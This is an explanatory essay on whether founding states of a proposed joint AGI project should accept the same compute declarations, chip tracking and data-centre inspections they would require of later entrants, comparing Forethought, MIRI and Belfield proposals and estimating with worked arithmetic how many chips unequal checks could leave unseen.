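# Should the Founders of a Joint AGI Project Accept the Checks They Demand of States That Join?

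## What would be checked, and who are the founders and entrants?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose name for AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. In a joint AGI project, several governments would sponsor and oversee its development, instead of leaving the work to rival companies and states. Several proposals for such a project would require states that want to join to declare how much computing power they have, let others track their AI chips, and open their data centres to inspectors. A government asked to accept these checks will ask whether the founding states accept them too. Doing so would let foreign inspectors into some of the most valuable computing sites in the world, but otherwise newcomers would have to take the founders' word for what happens inside.

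A founder is a state that sets up the project and writes its rules. An entrant is a state that applies or joins after others have written them. A state that arrives late is an entrant even if it is large and has many chips. Verification is reciprocal when the same rules cover founders and entrants, and one-sided when entrants face checks that founders do not.

Nobody knows which states would found a project. The United States and China have the leading AI developers, but both depend on supply chains that other countries partly control. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, the Netherlands makes the machines that print them, and South Korea makes much of their memory. Any of these countries might have the leverage to insist on a founder's seat. The effect of exempting founders from checks would also depend on who they were. If the United States and its allies founded the project and China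 applied later, China would be checked while its rivals were exempt. If the United States and China founded it together, each would probably demand strict checks on the other, but it is unclear whether anyone else could see the results.

Entrants would have a practical reason to care whether the founders are checked. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of a joint project in which states hand certain kinds of advanced AI development to a joint institution and outlaw that work everywhere else. The ban would have to cover the founders' own companies, which are the ones with the chips and staff to break it.

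### Why the checks start with chips

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Algorithms spread even more easily, in a paper or in a researcher's head. Chips are easier to track because they are physical objects, only a few companies make the advanced ones, and they run in buildings that use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat.

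The number of chips also limits what a state can train. Researchers measure a training run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Wasil and colleagues put the most powerful systems of 2024 at roughly 10²⁵ FLOP. The usual unit of computing capacity is the H100-equivalent, named after a chip made by the American company Nvidia. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, and a real training run gets perhaps 40% of that. One chip therefore does about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 290,000 chip-days. That is about a month with 10,000 chips, more than nine months with 1,000, and about eight years with 100. An inspector who knows how many chips a state has can therefore rule out some projects without examining any code.

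The limit loosens over time. The largest runs have grown well past 10²⁵ FLOP, newer chips each do more work, and better algorithms achieve the same ability with fewer operations. A threshold written in chips or FLOP therefore needs regular revision, and someone needs the power to revise it.

Wasil and colleagues list ten ways to detect training or data centres that break agreed limits. Five need no consent from the suspected state: satellite and other remote images, whistleblowers, measurements of electricity use, customs records and financial intelligence. Three more need the state to let inspectors into data centres, chip factories or AI developers. The last two depend on chips designed to report their own location or any unauthorised use.

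A founder with good satellites can watch an entrant whatever the treaty provides, but the entrant can watch the founder only as far as its own means allow. Commercial satellite images narrow that gap somewhat. The Open Nuclear Network, a non-state body, used them to show new tunnelling and drilling at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site. But remote methods can miss AI chips. By a rough estimate, 10,000 H100s with their servers and cooling draw about 14 megawatts, as much as many ordinary factories. A state that wanted to hide them could put the data centre inside a power plant, build it underground and pump the heat into a large body of water, or split the chips among several small sites. Finding chips hidden in these ways takes methods that need the state's consent, and founders can demand that consent from entrants while withholding their own.

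### Declarations, tracking and inspections

A compute declaration is a state's own report of the AI chips it holds (an ownership declaration) or of what they are running (a use declaration). Most chips belong to companies, so a government must first require them to report to it. The agreement must also specify which state declares a chip when its owner is based in one country and the data centre is in another.

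A declaration gives everyone else a figure to test, though it proves little by itself because a state that means to cheat will leave things out. A surge in chip imports, for instance, looks suspicious only when it far exceeds the needs of the sites a state has declared. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, similarly uses satellite images to evaluate what governments have told it. Wasil and colleagues want verification to give a warning before a cheating state has gained a meaningful advantage. If 10,000 chips can finish a large run in a month, a yearly use declaration could arrive long after the run was over.

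Chip tracking follows chips from the factory to the data centre. The simple form is a register of serial numbers, with a notice each time a chip changes hands or moves. Location signals add a physical test, in which a server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip puts the chip within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer without extracting the key from the chip. Using several servers in different places narrows the area where the chip could be.

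This kind of tracking can show that a chip has left the country that declared it, but not what the chip is computing. Finding that out would take hardware that reports on its own use. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues wrote that the hardware methods in particular might need more research, and that nobody had yet established how well some of them work in practice. Chips that a state bought before the register opened, or makes in its own factories, are also missing from the register until their owner enters them. Founders are likely to hold many chips of both kinds.

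Inspectors visiting a data centre can count the chips, compare serial numbers with the register, and see whether the site follows any rules on hardware. Some visits would be scheduled. Others would be challenge inspections, made at short notice when another member suspects a violation at a site. These are the main defence against a state that hides evidence before a scheduled visit. Visits can show how large a data centre is, but they reveal little about what it has computed. Wasil and colleagues think the chips would probably also have to keep activity logs for inspections to catch an unauthorised training run.

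Inspectors can go further and visit the AI developer to interview staff, audit documents and training transcripts, and perhaps review code. They would learn far more there about what a state is building, but they would also come closest to what a founder most wants to protect.

### Five ways in which checks can be unequal

"One-sided" covers several different arrangements, and a state can accept some of them while refusing others.

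1. Who owes the duty. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, members without nuclear weapons must accept the IAEA's checks, known as safeguards, and the five members that the treaty recognises as nuclear-armed need not.
2. Who is inspected. Those five have each opened chosen civilian sites to safeguards by what diplomats call a voluntary offer, and the IAEA then picks only some of the sites to visit.
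3. Who inspects and sees the results. In the Blue Lantern programme, the US State Department checks foreign buyers of American defence equipment before and after shipment, and the buyers get no matching right to check the United States.
4. Who can block an inspection. When the United States accepted the IAEA's wider inspection rules, it kept a right to exclude activities of direct national security significance, which states without nuclear weapons do not have.
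5. Who must comply first. A country that applies to join the European Union brings its laws into line with the Union's before it enters, and the existing members decide when it has done enough.

An agreement can treat members equally on one of these points and unequally on another. Suppose every member of a joint AGI project must make the same declaration and may request a challenge inspection, but a board made up only of founders must approve each visit. The founders could then keep inspectors out of their own data centres, even though every member has the same duty.

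Inequality in timing ends once the founders undergo the same checks, which makes it look like the mildest of the five, but an entrant cannot take back what it has already disclosed. If the founders delay their own checks, the entrant's only remedy is to leave, and by then the founders know where its chips are.

The same rules can also burden members unequally, and here they may burden the founders more. If members had to declare only sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, a small entrant might have nothing to report while a founder had to describe dozens of buildings. Founders can be expected to resist reciprocity partly because they would have more to disclose.

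### The situation in December 2026

No joint AGI project exists, but during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for AI incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House fact sheet set the next exchange for November at the latest and did not define what would count as an incident. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) The two governments had held a first round at trade talks shortly before, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

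It is unclear whether the November exchange happened. Before the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the meeting to advance the dialogue, with an exchange of methods for testing models. Donald Trump and Xi did discuss AI there on 19 November, but accounts describe a conversation between the two leaders, not a session of the dialogue. Five days later, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary on what the dialogue should take up next, still described the next round as set for November. Captions go out of date easily, so this is weak evidence either way.

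The leaders' meeting produced statements of principle. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump told NBC that the two sides favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not defined them, as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported. No way of checking either point was announced. Chip counts would do little to verify the military point, because they cannot show whether an officer approved a strike.

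The incident channel is reciprocal, since each side is supposed to warn the other, but it relies entirely on self-reporting. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that in mid-November the public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The two governments are not reported to have agreed to any inspections.

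In November the United States also joined eight partners in a pact to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. The pact's reported purpose is to protect its members from an outsider, and the summary mentions no inspections of the members themselves.

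Governments do check AI chips in one setting, US controls on exported chips, and those checks run in one direction.

The American position on international oversight is also a problem for any reciprocal scheme. After the September agreement, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue must not drift toward global governance and that the United States rejects "a globalist scheme of control", as Stan reported. In Shenzhen, Trump again warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Unless the American position changes, a project the United States helps found would probably begin with American data centres closed to international inspectors.

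## What do existing proposals ask of founders?

Forethought, a research group that studies how the world might handle very advanced AI, sets out an unusually concrete plan for a joint AGI project in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). It calls the project an "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that set up the first global communications satellite system. Nine states would found it: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and would sell shares in the project to states that join later. Forethought calls the plan a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

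*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the best source of detail on verification, although its aim is the opposite of a joint AGI project's. The draft agreement's fifteen articles would stop anyone building AI much smarter than humans until it can be done safely. The authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. The United States and China would lead the coalition and other states would join them, so the relationship between founders and entrants would be much like that in a joint project. The authors also suggest a globally monitored AI project as one of the conditions for lifting the ban.

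*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes several institutions that would support each other. An international AI agency would set safety standards and check that states follow them. A Secure Chips Agreement would keep advanced chips from states that fail the check. A partnership of the United States, its allies and leading companies would train the most powerful models.

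All three plans apply their basic duties to founders as well as entrants. The founders' advantages come mostly from the rules on who receives the evidence and who can stop an inspection or a penalty.

### The same duties on paper

Under Forethought's draft treaty, a member may train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP only if the organisation approves. The member must also accept oversight to show that the model is not gaining the ability to automate much of AI research. The United States has the same duty as a country that joins late. A country that stays outside can receive some of the profits and buy access to the project's models only if it has "verifiably" kept to the same limit.

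A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take a million H100s about a month, so few entrants could break the limit. Among the members, it would mainly restrain American companies.

Scher and colleagues set their limits far lower. They would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10²² FLOP. Each party would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, it would have to register the location, type, number and serial numbers of those chips, and it would have to update the register at least every 90 days. To move any chips, it would have to give 14 days' notice and get the approval of the coalition's technical body.

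Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares such a cluster to what a well-funded university lab might have, so many states would have clusters to declare. The United States and China would still give up the most, because companies in both countries had already trained models above the proposed ban's threshold. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would lose its technological lead under their agreement.

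Belfield's chip agreement also applies the same rules to every member. Members would track their advanced chips, bring their AI regulation into line with the agency's standards, and export large quantities of chips only to states that the agency has found compliant. But the penalty for non-compliance is the loss of imported chips, which would not threaten every member equally. The states that control the chip supply chain could cut off a non-compliant entrant, but penalising the United States would require Taiwan to stop supplying the country it depends on for its defence.

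Belfield expects critics to object to the agreement, as they have to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because it divides states that are allowed a dangerous capability from those that are not. He says Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent the condition, since they import many chips and had no effective regime for frontier AI when he wrote. He answers that American export controls already restrict advanced chips worldwide, and that his agreement would at least give states a way to qualify for those chips. An entrant could prefer this to the present controls and still object that the United States risks much less if it fails.

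### Whose data centres would inspectors enter?

Scher and colleagues' proposal comes closest to full reciprocity. It would require continuous checks on what the chips are doing at every declared facility, including those in the United States and China. These checks might include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power and heat measurements, and rerunning some declared computations to see whether the results match. If the technical body could not verify a cluster, the owner would have to switch it off.

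The exception is for sites that matter to national security, where the technical body could rely more on automated checks and give foreign inspectors less physical access. Any party could benefit from this, but the United States and China probably have the most computing at such sites, and the technical body would answer to a council that at first includes only those two countries. Scher and colleagues want the exception because intelligence agencies and armed forces may refuse any monitoring of their data centres. They acknowledge that different treatment could damage the agreement if members see it as unfair.

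Forethought's draft treaty has much less on inspection. It provides for oversight of training runs that members submit for approval, but contains no chip register, no inspectorate and no procedure for finding unreported runs. Neither founders nor entrants could tell from the draft what they would have to open to inspectors.

Forethought relies more on shared control of the equipment. Half of the project's computing would be in the United States and the rest in other founding states. The leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allows, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. These measures are meant to stop the United States from taking over the data centres and the model once AGI exists.

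A government with a kill switch can stop a data centre without knowing what the chips are computing. This would protect the other founders from some kinds of betrayal without requiring much disclosure. But the switches would be in the project's own data centres, so they could not stop a secret training run at a private American site. Entrants would have neither a switch nor a share of the weights. Both devices appear in Forethought's description of the plan but not in the treaty text in the appendix.

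In Belfield's partnership, the computing clusters would be in the United States and American national security agencies would protect them. The project might give trained models to licensed companies or public bodies in partner countries. Someone would then have to check that these recipients did not copy the weights or train dangerous abilities into the model. Belfield compares this to monitoring nuclear power stations that receive fuel from a central enrichment plant. A partner that wanted its own copy of the model would therefore have to accept inspectors.

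Belfield leaves room for checks on the project itself. He suggests that the international agency could oversee the partnership as well as the licensed bodies, and that the project could eventually share information with rivals or even become a main site for inspections. These checks are possibilities for later phases, and no state would have a right to them from the start. He also thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China. In that case, the country most worried about an American-led project could not help inspect it unless the project made a separate arrangement.

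### Who would see the evidence?

The MIRI draft would have the United States and China check each other strictly. Before any training run above 10²² FLOP could begin, inspectors from both countries would have to be at the site and approve it in writing. The developer would have to give the technical body supervised access to all the training code and data. American and Chinese companies would need the other country's consent even for quite small runs. A Brazilian company would need consent from both countries, while Brazil would have no say over American or Chinese runs.

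The two founders would also interview researchers in other countries and could place auditors inside high-risk organisations. The technical body would have to give both founders everything it received or produced.

Other parties would have some ways to check on the United States and China. They could watch both countries' sites with their own satellites and other remote sensors, and every party would promise not to interfere with this monitoring or hide its activities. They could help monitor the first round of moving chips into declared facilities. Each would have a representative on the division that decides which AI research to restrict, and whistleblowers in any member state would have legal protection and could seek asylum in another. The council could invite selected states to its discussions and show them sensitive information. But the articles do not guarantee an ordinary member access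 to the full register of American chips or to reports from inspections of those chips.

Scher and colleagues give several reasons for this arrangement. No agreement can work without the United States and China, which lead the field. Neither would trust an international body's conclusions without doing its own analysis, so each needs the underlying data. Building on their existing intelligence services also lets them keep more autonomy than handing the work to someone else would. A small council can also change the rules quickly as the technology changes. Scher and colleagues do not insist that the council stay at two members, and they expect states to bargain for seats according to their leverage. MIRI describes the council's membership as "initially and perhaps ultimately" the two founders.

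These are good reasons to give the United States and China the evidence, but weaker reasons to keep it from everyone else. If Japan or India received the same inspection reports, the United States would still see everything it needed from China, and the council would still have only two votes to count. Secrecy might be a better argument for restricting access, since any government that receives a list of data centres could leak it. But the same risk applies to the entrants' data, which two foreign governments would receive in full.

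In Belfield's partnership, allies would probably be notified and consulted but have no formal rights over decisions. He argues that this would still make secret runs harder than in a purely national project, because the partners would have to share some information about each run's timing, length, computing power and data. This seems right for runs inside the project, but the shared information would tell allies little about a separate American programme. Belfield argues that as the joint investment grows, a participant becomes less likely to be hiding a project of similar size. But a smaller secret project could still be dangerous if it had better algorithms.

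Forethought would give a seat on the board of governors to each country with more than 1% of the investment. The plan does not specify what verification reports the board would receive, or whether smaller members would see them.

### Who could stop an inspection or a penalty?

Under the MIRI draft, any party could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the council calling for one. But the council acts by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto a visit to their own sites. A state that joins could block a visit only if one of these two founders took its side. The draft takes its challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which no single state can veto a visit.

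Some limits on inspections apply equally to every country. The inspected state and the state that requested the visit must both approve the inspectors, and no country can receive more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the council changes the limit. An entrant could therefore object to particular inspectors, but it could not stop the visit.

The founders' vetoes extend beyond inspections. The council would also decide whether a party had broken the agreement and whether to demand more monitoring, make that party give up chips, or call for sanctions. A founder could block such a finding against itself. Adding members to the council would not solve this, because each new member would gain the same veto and become harder to inspect. To make the founders as open to inspection as everyone else, the council would need a different voting rule, or a rule that members cannot vote on their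 own cases.

In Forethought's plan, votes follow shares in the project. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, half of it divided equally and half by population. Later members and companies could buy the remaining 23%. If countries bought all of it, everyone outside the founding group would hold at most 33%. (The founders might also receive part of the 10%, which would reduce that figure.)

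Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes, and the treaty text lists enforcement among them. Several things follow:

- The United States could block enforcement against itself, because everyone else together would have only 48%.
- The founders together would have 67%, just enough to pass a major decision without any entrant.
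- The entrants' 33% would fall just short of the third they would need to block one, even if they all voted together.

The founders' majority is thin. The eight smaller founders hold about 1.9% each on average, so if one of them voted against the others, the rest would have about 65% and would need votes from entrants. Entrants would therefore have influence when the founders disagreed. They would have the least influence when the founders were united, which is when an entrant accused of cheating would most need votes.

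Companies complicate the count because their shares would carry no votes. Forethought does not specify whether two-thirds means two-thirds of all shares or only of those that can vote. If it means all shares, the founders' 67% still suffices. If it means voting shares only, each share that a company buys increases the weight of everyone else's:

| Share of votes | Countries buy all 23 points | Companies buy 10 points | Companies buy all 23 points |
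|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | 57.8% | 67.5% |
| Other founders | 15% | 16.7% | 19.5% |
| Everyone else | 33% | 25.6% | 13% |

Once companies owned 22 of the 23 points, the United States alone would have two-thirds of the votes. It might get there sooner, because the treaty text lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, which suggests that shares held by countries outside the project would not vote either. If none of the 10% for countries in good standing carried votes, the founders would start with about 74% of the votes, and the United States alone would reach two-thirds when companies had bought 12 points.

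The plan's main text also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree to a major decision, a safeguard that the treaty text omits. With nine founders, the United States would need the support of five others, so it could not outvote its allies with the help of entrants or through company purchases. The rule would give entrants no power, since only founders count towards the two-thirds.

The main text and the treaty text also list different major decisions, and only the treaty text's list includes enforcement. If enforcement were an ordinary decision, the United States could use its 52% to order it against any other member and still refuse it against itself. Neither list includes approving a training run above 10²⁷ FLOP. On a plain reading, then, every member has the same duty to seek approval, but the United States could approve its own companies' runs.

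Forethought defends the 52% share as necessary for American participation, since the likely alternative is a project that the United States controls completely. Its model is Intelsat's first agreement, from 1964. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and members who joined later could hold no more than 17% between them. The founders' shares shrank as others joined, but the American share could never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% of the votes from other members. Later members could have nearly twice as large a share in the AGI version, but Intelsat's votes were about running satellites, and a member could lose a vote without exposing its secrets or letting a rival cheat.

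Belfield considers equal votes, votes weighted by contributions, and consensus. He thinks any of them could lead to deadlock or leave the United States outvoted, so he expects the American government to be the main decision-maker. Allies could complain or leave. He points to the F-35 fighter jet programme, in which the United States had first access and its partners' access depended partly on how much they paid.

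### Who would have to comply first?

The MIRI draft gives all its original parties the same 120 days to register and gather their chips, so the founders could not demand an entrant's register while postponing their own. In the gradual route that MIRI also sketches, the United States and China would start before anyone else. The larger inequality would come later, because the two founders could amend the agreement without the other members' consent.

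A member that disliked an amendment could leave, but only after giving 12 months' notice and either sending its large chip clusters abroad or having them permanently disabled. Even after it left, other states could take what the draft calls protective actions if they had credible evidence that the former member was working towards superintelligence. These actions range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. The same exit rules apply to the United States and China, but few entrants could enforce them against either country. Leaving would therefore be a poor remedy for an entrant if the founders changed the terms or avoided their own inspections.

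Belfield proposes a different order, in which an importing state would have to pass the agency's check before it could accumulate large numbers of advanced chips, while the founders would already have theirs. He notes that chips are hard to stockpile because new generations soon make old ones uncompetitive, so a certified state would need to stay certified. He also suggests that the AI project could require allies that want to join to be members of the chip agreement.

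Under Forethought's plan, a small group of democracies would form a coalition and settle the founders' terms with the United States before inviting others. The treaty text describes the result as an interim arrangement, with permanent terms to follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner. The interim arrangement copies Intelsat, where the United States got favourable terms quickly by promising to renegotiate them. According to Forethought, those talks began in 1969, and the new agreement took effect in 1973. It capped the American vote at 40% and took management of the system away from an American company.

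That precedent might persuade an entrant to accept unequal terms for a few years. But the AGI project's deadline could fall after the project had built the AGI that members joined to influence. The United States would have less reason to make concessions by then, unless the other founders' kill switches and shares of the weights still gave them some leverage. Entrants would have neither, and their 33% of the votes could not block a permanent agreement that the founders supported.

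### Could one standard apply to everyone?

A different approach is to assess governments and let them inspect data centres. In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organisation that would certify jurisdictions. Belfield compares it to the international bodies for civil aviation, shipping and money laundering control. Assessors would examine whether a state regulates its AI developers properly, and could apply the same test to the United States as to a state that wants to join.

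Founders might accept certification of their regulators more easily than direct inspection because foreign inspectors would not need to visit their most valuable sites, but entrants would learn less for the same reason. A certificate could show that the American regulator had adequate powers and staff, but an entrant would still depend on that regulator to find and report a secret training run. Belfield's agency would monitor companies and data centres directly, though he regards the two designs as points on a spectrum. For instance, an organisation could certify every government and also inspect a few sites in each country to check its regulator's reports.

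Certification also needs a penalty for states that fail. Belfield notes that, unlike the IAEA, the aviation, shipping and money-laundering bodies have no non-proliferation treaty behind them. Linking certificates to chip exports would create a penalty, but founders that produce chips would again have less to fear from it.

Some plans avoid unequal inspections by requiring almost no inspections. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes letting one or more companies develop AGI and sell shares to people and governments around the world. In the American version, a single foreign country might own up to about 20% of the company. The US government would set safety rules and could stop development, but it would promise not to nationalise the company or force foreign owners to sell.

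Investors would not have to declare their chips under the basic model, although shares with extra votes might be reserved for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. The host government would not have to admit foreign inspectors either. Bostrom relies on property law and on powerful investors' wish to protect what they own. If the United States broke its promises, other governments might seize data centres on their own territory or use a shared mechanism to disable important hardware. Foreign shareholders would be treated more equally than entrants in the other plans, but ownership alone would not let them verify that the host was following its own safety rules. Bostrom leaves that verification to separate international agreements.

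Who writes the rules also matters. If a group of middle powers started the project, the United States would be the one joining. Belfield imagines such a group combining the Dutch and East Asian chip industries, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. He considers this a second-best option and doubts that East Asian allies would risk losing American protection. Forethought treats a rival project mainly as a threat that allies could use, along with refusing to supply chips or chipmaking machines, to get better terms from Washington.

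Neither author describes the checks that middle powers would accept. I guess they would favour reciprocal checks, since they have fewer large data centres to open to inspectors and would want a strong claim to inspect American ones.

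## How much could go unseen if only entrants are checked?

The founders of a joint AGI project would probably hold most of its members' chips. If the project checked only entrants, most of the group's computing power would go unchecked, including nearly all of what the largest training runs need. Simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how large that gap could be and when entrants' smaller stocks would matter too.

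### Where the world's AI chips are

According to the latest national estimates, in *Geopolitics of AI* by the research group Epoch AI, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries. The American share is rising, and 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reported that it reached 78% of the computing power added in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many are weaker models, so its share of computing power is lower.

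Epoch AI's method relies on customs records, which works because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so most chips cross a border on the way to their first owner. The records are less reliable if the chips move again. For instance, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, interprets the difference as a sign of smuggling.

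Estimates of total chip smuggling into China vary widely. Epoch AI made one estimate from allegations about chips leaving legitimate supply chains and another from evidence of resale inside China, and the two ranges overlapped substantially. Its overall range is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, and the median of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 for 2024 and 2025, but this counts chips rather than H100-equivalents.

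The Federal Reserve (2026) treated the Chinese figures in an Epoch AI dataset on large computing clusters as lower bounds, because coverage was limited and the sector is opaque. China's true share could therefore be well above 10%, though it is probably not close to the American share.

The national figures also depend on whether a chip counts towards the country where it is located or its owner's country. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The American share by location is similar, although some of these companies' chips are abroad and other companies also own chips in the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) adds that customers can rent many of these machines remotely, so a machine's location does not show who uses it. If a project inspected every data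 centre on an entrant's territory, some of the chips it counted might belong to a founder's companies.

Estimates of the world's total AI computing capacity are also rough. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts it at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three in global top 60*, reports that Epoch AI counted just over 60 very large data centres in July 2026, with about 12 million H100-equivalents between them, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed total. That implies a world total of about 44 million. Rapid growth probably explains much of the difference, although some of the sites Epoch AI counted were still under construction.

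### An invented coalition

Suppose a project has three members. The numbers below are invented and do not describe real states.

| Member | H100-equivalents | Sites | 5% of the chips | Time for those chips to do 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder A | 10 million | 200 | 500,000 | 59 days |
| Founder B | 1 million | 30 | 50,000 | 1.6 years |
| Entrant C | 200,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 8 years |

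The last column uses the H100's exact peak, 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, and again assumes that training runs at 40% of that peak. At that rate, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold for approval in Forethought's draft treaty, takes about 29 million chip-days.

C has less than 2% of the coalition's chips. If inspectors checked only entrants, they would leave more than 98% of the chips unexamined, even if they accounted for every chip in C.

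Now suppose that inspectors check all three members and fail to account for 5% of the chips in each. A's missing chips could finish the run in about two months, while C's would take eight years, by which time they would be badly out of date. Even if C diverted its entire stock, the run would take 146 days, and its companies, customers and neighbours would notice that all other AI work in the country had stopped.

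Checking A and C to the same percentage error would still let A hide fifty times as many chips as C, which is a problem for people who want identical checks. To leave only 10,000 chips unaccounted for in A, as in C, inspectors would need to account for 99.9% of A's stock.

Founder A's size is plausible, because the United States probably has more chips. If the world has about 44 million H100-equivalents and 72% of them are in the United States, the American stock is about 30 million. If 5% of those went unseen, they could finish a 10²⁷ FLOP run in about 20 days. On the same assumptions, China would have a little over 4 million, and 5% of its stock would take between four and five months. The world total is a rough estimate, but even if it were half as large, the unseen American chips would need only about 40 days.

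The real times could be longer or shorter. Half a million chips scattered among many buildings would probably run less efficiently than the same number in one place, and most of a country's missing chips may be in storage or doing ordinary work but recorded incorrectly. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that major AI developers now widely use 8-bit numbers in training. Chips can usually do about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, so a run that used 8-bit numbers throughout could take about half as long. The fifty-to-one ratio between A and C would stay the same.

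### What would twenty inspections find?

Inspectors would not need to visit every site to deter cheating if each visit had a reasonable chance of finding it. Suppose a country has N sites, k of them are breaking the rules, and inspectors choose n sites at random. The probability that they visit at least one of the violating sites is

1 − C(N−k, n) / C(N, n)

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n sites out of N (and has nothing to do with entrant C). The fraction is the share of possible choices that miss every violating site.

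If A is breaking the rules at two of its 200 sites and inspectors visit 20, the probability that they miss both is 180/200 × 179/199, or about 81%. In B, with the same 20 visits and two violating sites, it is 10%. In C, the inspectors could visit every site twice.

Equal numbers of inspections therefore give very unequal scrutiny. The MIRI draft's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year for each country would protect A much more than C, even though the wording is the same for both. Inspectors would need 59 visits for an even chance of finding one of A's two violating sites, and 155 for a 95% chance. If A were exempt, they would make no visits and have no chance of finding either site.

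Timing increases A's advantage. If inspectors spread 20 visits evenly over a year, only about three would fall within a 59-day training run, and the inspectors would have about a 3% chance of reaching one of the two sites during the run. A later visit might still find evidence if the chips kept reliable logs.

The formula also assumes that inspectors who reach a violating site always recognise the violation. If they recognised it only half the time, the 19% would fall to about 10%. Such a low rate is more likely for rules about what chips compute than for rules about how many chips there are.

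Two assumptions favour A. The first is that inspectors choose sites at random. Real challenge inspections would follow suspicions, so good intelligence could send inspectors to the right building much more often than chance would. The second is that A needs only two sites, when it might need more. Its average site has 50,000 chips, so 500,000 would fill ten average sites, and 20 random visits would have a 66% chance of reaching at least one of those. Using only two sites would mean putting about 250,000 chips in each. Data centres of that size exist, and Epoch AI's record of the largest sites includes one that had reached 300,000 H100-equivalents by June 2025. But outsiders know more about the largest sites than about any others.

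### Can outsiders already see the founders?

A founder could argue that its biggest data centres are impossible to miss, so nobody needs a treaty to find them. This argument has considerable merit. Epoch AI lists the data centres that have successively held the record for capacity, with the date, capacity, owner and user of each. The record has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI can study Chinese sites too, and estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has just 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that is the world's largest.

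But the very large data centres in the July 2026 count hold only about 27% of the world's deployed computing power. If A's chips were divided in the same way, 7.3 million would be outside such centres. Five per cent of those could still finish the run in about 80 days.

Others can also know where a data centre is without knowing what is being trained there. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the search for undeclared computing into two tasks: making sure that no state has data centres that others do not know about, and accounting for how known data centres use their chips. Satellite images and public information, which the paper treats as less robust supplements to its main verification methods, help mainly with the first task. The second may matter more for a founder with hundreds of publicly known data centres, because its 500,000 unaccounted-for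 chips could be in those buildings.

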